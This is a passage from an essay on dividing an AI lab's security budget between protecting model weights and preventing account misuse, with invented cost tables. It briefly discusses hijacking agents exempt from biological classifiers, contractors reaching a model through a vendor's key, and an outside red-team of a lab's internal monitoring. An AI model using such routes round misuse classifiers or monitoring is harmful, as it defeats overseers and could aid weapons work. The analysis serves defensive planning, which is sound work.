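In the invented table, states account for 150 of the 200 units of loss from theft. Now assume that a complete isolated network, costing 80 units, would reduce those losses by 90%, and that anything cheaper would not reduce them at all. The other 50 units of loss from theft and the 100 units from account misuse follow the same curves as before.

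| Plan (all figures invented) | Loss from state theft | Loss from other theft | Loss from accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 / 33, no isolated network | 150 | 9 | 19 | 178 |
| 48 / 52, no isolated network | 150 | 15 | 7 | 172 |
| 80 / 20, with the isolated network | 15 | 7 | 37 | 59 |

The split that was best under the smooth curve is now the worst of the three. It spends more on weights than the lab needs to stop gangs and insiders, but not enough to stop a state, and it leaves too little for accounts. The lab should either complete the network or accept the risk from states this year and spend more on accounts.

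If the network cost 120 units, the lab couldn't pay for it from one year's budget, but it could spread the work over two years or share the cost with a government or another lab. A half-finished network would give no protection against a spy service in the first year, but the money spent on it wouldn't be wasted if the lab finished the network in the second.

Real protection probably increases more gradually than this. RAND describes its grades of attacker as thresholds along a continuum, and a state's routine operations are weaker than its top-priority ones. A partly finished defence may stop some of these operations or make them more expensive. Brundage usefully suggests aiming to make stealing a model cost much more than building an equivalent one. A lab can approach that target gradually, and a state may lose interest before a break-in becomes impossible.

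### Rare catastrophes

In the invented table, weapon builders with accounts contribute 10 units of expected annual loss, based on one attempt a century, a 1% chance of success and a loss of 100,000 units. If the chance of success were 10%, they would contribute 100 units, and the best share of the budget for accounts would rise from 33% to 42%. If attempts were also ten times as frequent, the contribution would be 1,000 units and the best share would be 65%. The split would then depend more on two guesses about something that has never happened than on all the lab's records of fraud, extortion and espionage.

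The published estimates are about as uncertain as the invented ones. Anthropic's August report considers well-resourced groups that might design a new biological weapon. According to thezvi's summary, it gives each group a 1 to 10% chance of trying, each attempt a 1 to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon a 5 to 20% chance of use per decade. The product of the three high figures is 400 times the product of the three low ones. Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2% a year, as near the top of the range for the overall risk. thezvi thinks that some of the inputs are much too low, and that anyone so unsure of the threat should be suspicious of such a small answer.

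If such a weapon caused $20 trillion of damage (an invented figure), the expected loss would be $40 billion a year at a probability of 1 in 50 per decade, and $100 million a year at a probability 400 times lower. With the higher loss, the lab could ignore every other row in its table, but the lower one is comparable to the loss from a few dozen extortion crews. Only an unknown part of either loss would be due to one lab's model.

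A lab can sometimes narrow the range by checking whether anyone has carried out an easier, profitable version of the same attack. Anthropic considered whether someone could hijack agents that are exempt from its biological classifiers and use them for weapons work. If that method worked, criminals would have a strong reason to use it to get free computing for ordinary tasks, which would be much easier. No large scheme like that has come to light, so hijacking agents for weapons work is probably very difficult too. The argument is weaker for a state, which could keep its method secret and wouldn't need the free computing.

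For the rest, it is better to leave catastrophes out of the split and set a minimum for each. The lab could require classifiers for biological misuse on every route into the model, and a certain standard of weight security for any model that could help design a weapon, even if the formula would put the next unit of spending elsewhere. It would then use the formula to divide the money above those minimums. The minimums are a matter of judgement, but people can see them and argue about them, which is hard to do with a probability hidden in a spreadsheet.

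### Costs that aren't in the budget

A budget that counts only money understates the burden of weight protection because it leaves out delays to research, which Brundage considers the main drawback of security. He says even company phones and two-factor logins annoy people.

To include the delay, the lab can count it against the budget. Suppose every unit spent on weights also delays research by an amount worth half a unit, and the 100 units have to cover the delay as well as the spending. The best plan is then to spend about 46 on weights and 31 on accounts, with the other 23 covering the delay. These figures are also invented. Spending on accounts hardly changes, while spending on weights falls by almost a third. The lab should then look for weight controls that cause less delay, because halving the delay would free money for more protection.

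Account safeguards also have hidden costs. When a classifier blocks honest security testers, the lab loses customers, some of whom will move to a competitor with weaker checks. Slower research can benefit the public if the lab is building something it can't yet control, so the price the lab puts on delay may be too high from everyone else's point of view.

A lab with plenty of money may have only six engineers who understand both its serving systems and its security. It should then do the calculation in engineer-weeks rather than dollars, because an inexpensive project could occupy all six for months.

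### Signs of a bad division

The clearest warning sign is a lab that tightly controls its weights but doesn't monitor its vendors' API keys. More money for weight protection would not have stopped the contractors who used a key to reach Mythos Preview. It is just as bad for a lab to have excellent misuse classifiers while hundreds of its employees can copy the model.

A missing row in the table of attackers is harder to spot. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". No formula could have given those platforms the right budget, because they weren't in the calculation. A lab can look for such gaps by listing every key and login that reaches a model and checking which row of the table covers each one.

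The lab should also record how it learns of each incident. An outside tip exposed the contractors, and missing jobs exposed the unmonitored agents. If outsiders or visible damage reveal most of a lab's incidents, it is spending too little on logging and detection compared with prevention.

Known weaknesses left unfixed suggest the lab has money to find problems but too few people to fix them. A researcher from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None was as severe as those the company already knew about. thezvi first took this as good news, then decided it wasn't, because it meant the worst known problems were still there.

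Another bad sign is a project to keep out state attackers that gets a third of the funding it needs every year, because it uses up money without ever reaching the level of security that would stop them. A split that stays the same through several model releases, or changes after every headline, is also a bad sign, because the managers probably aren't using their own estimates.

Outsiders can find problems that the lab's own staff are used to or would rather not raise. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of the risk reports but hadn't done so by August. A reviewer could pick one vendor's key and one copy of the weights and ask the lab to show who used each last week, with no need to recalculate the whole budget.
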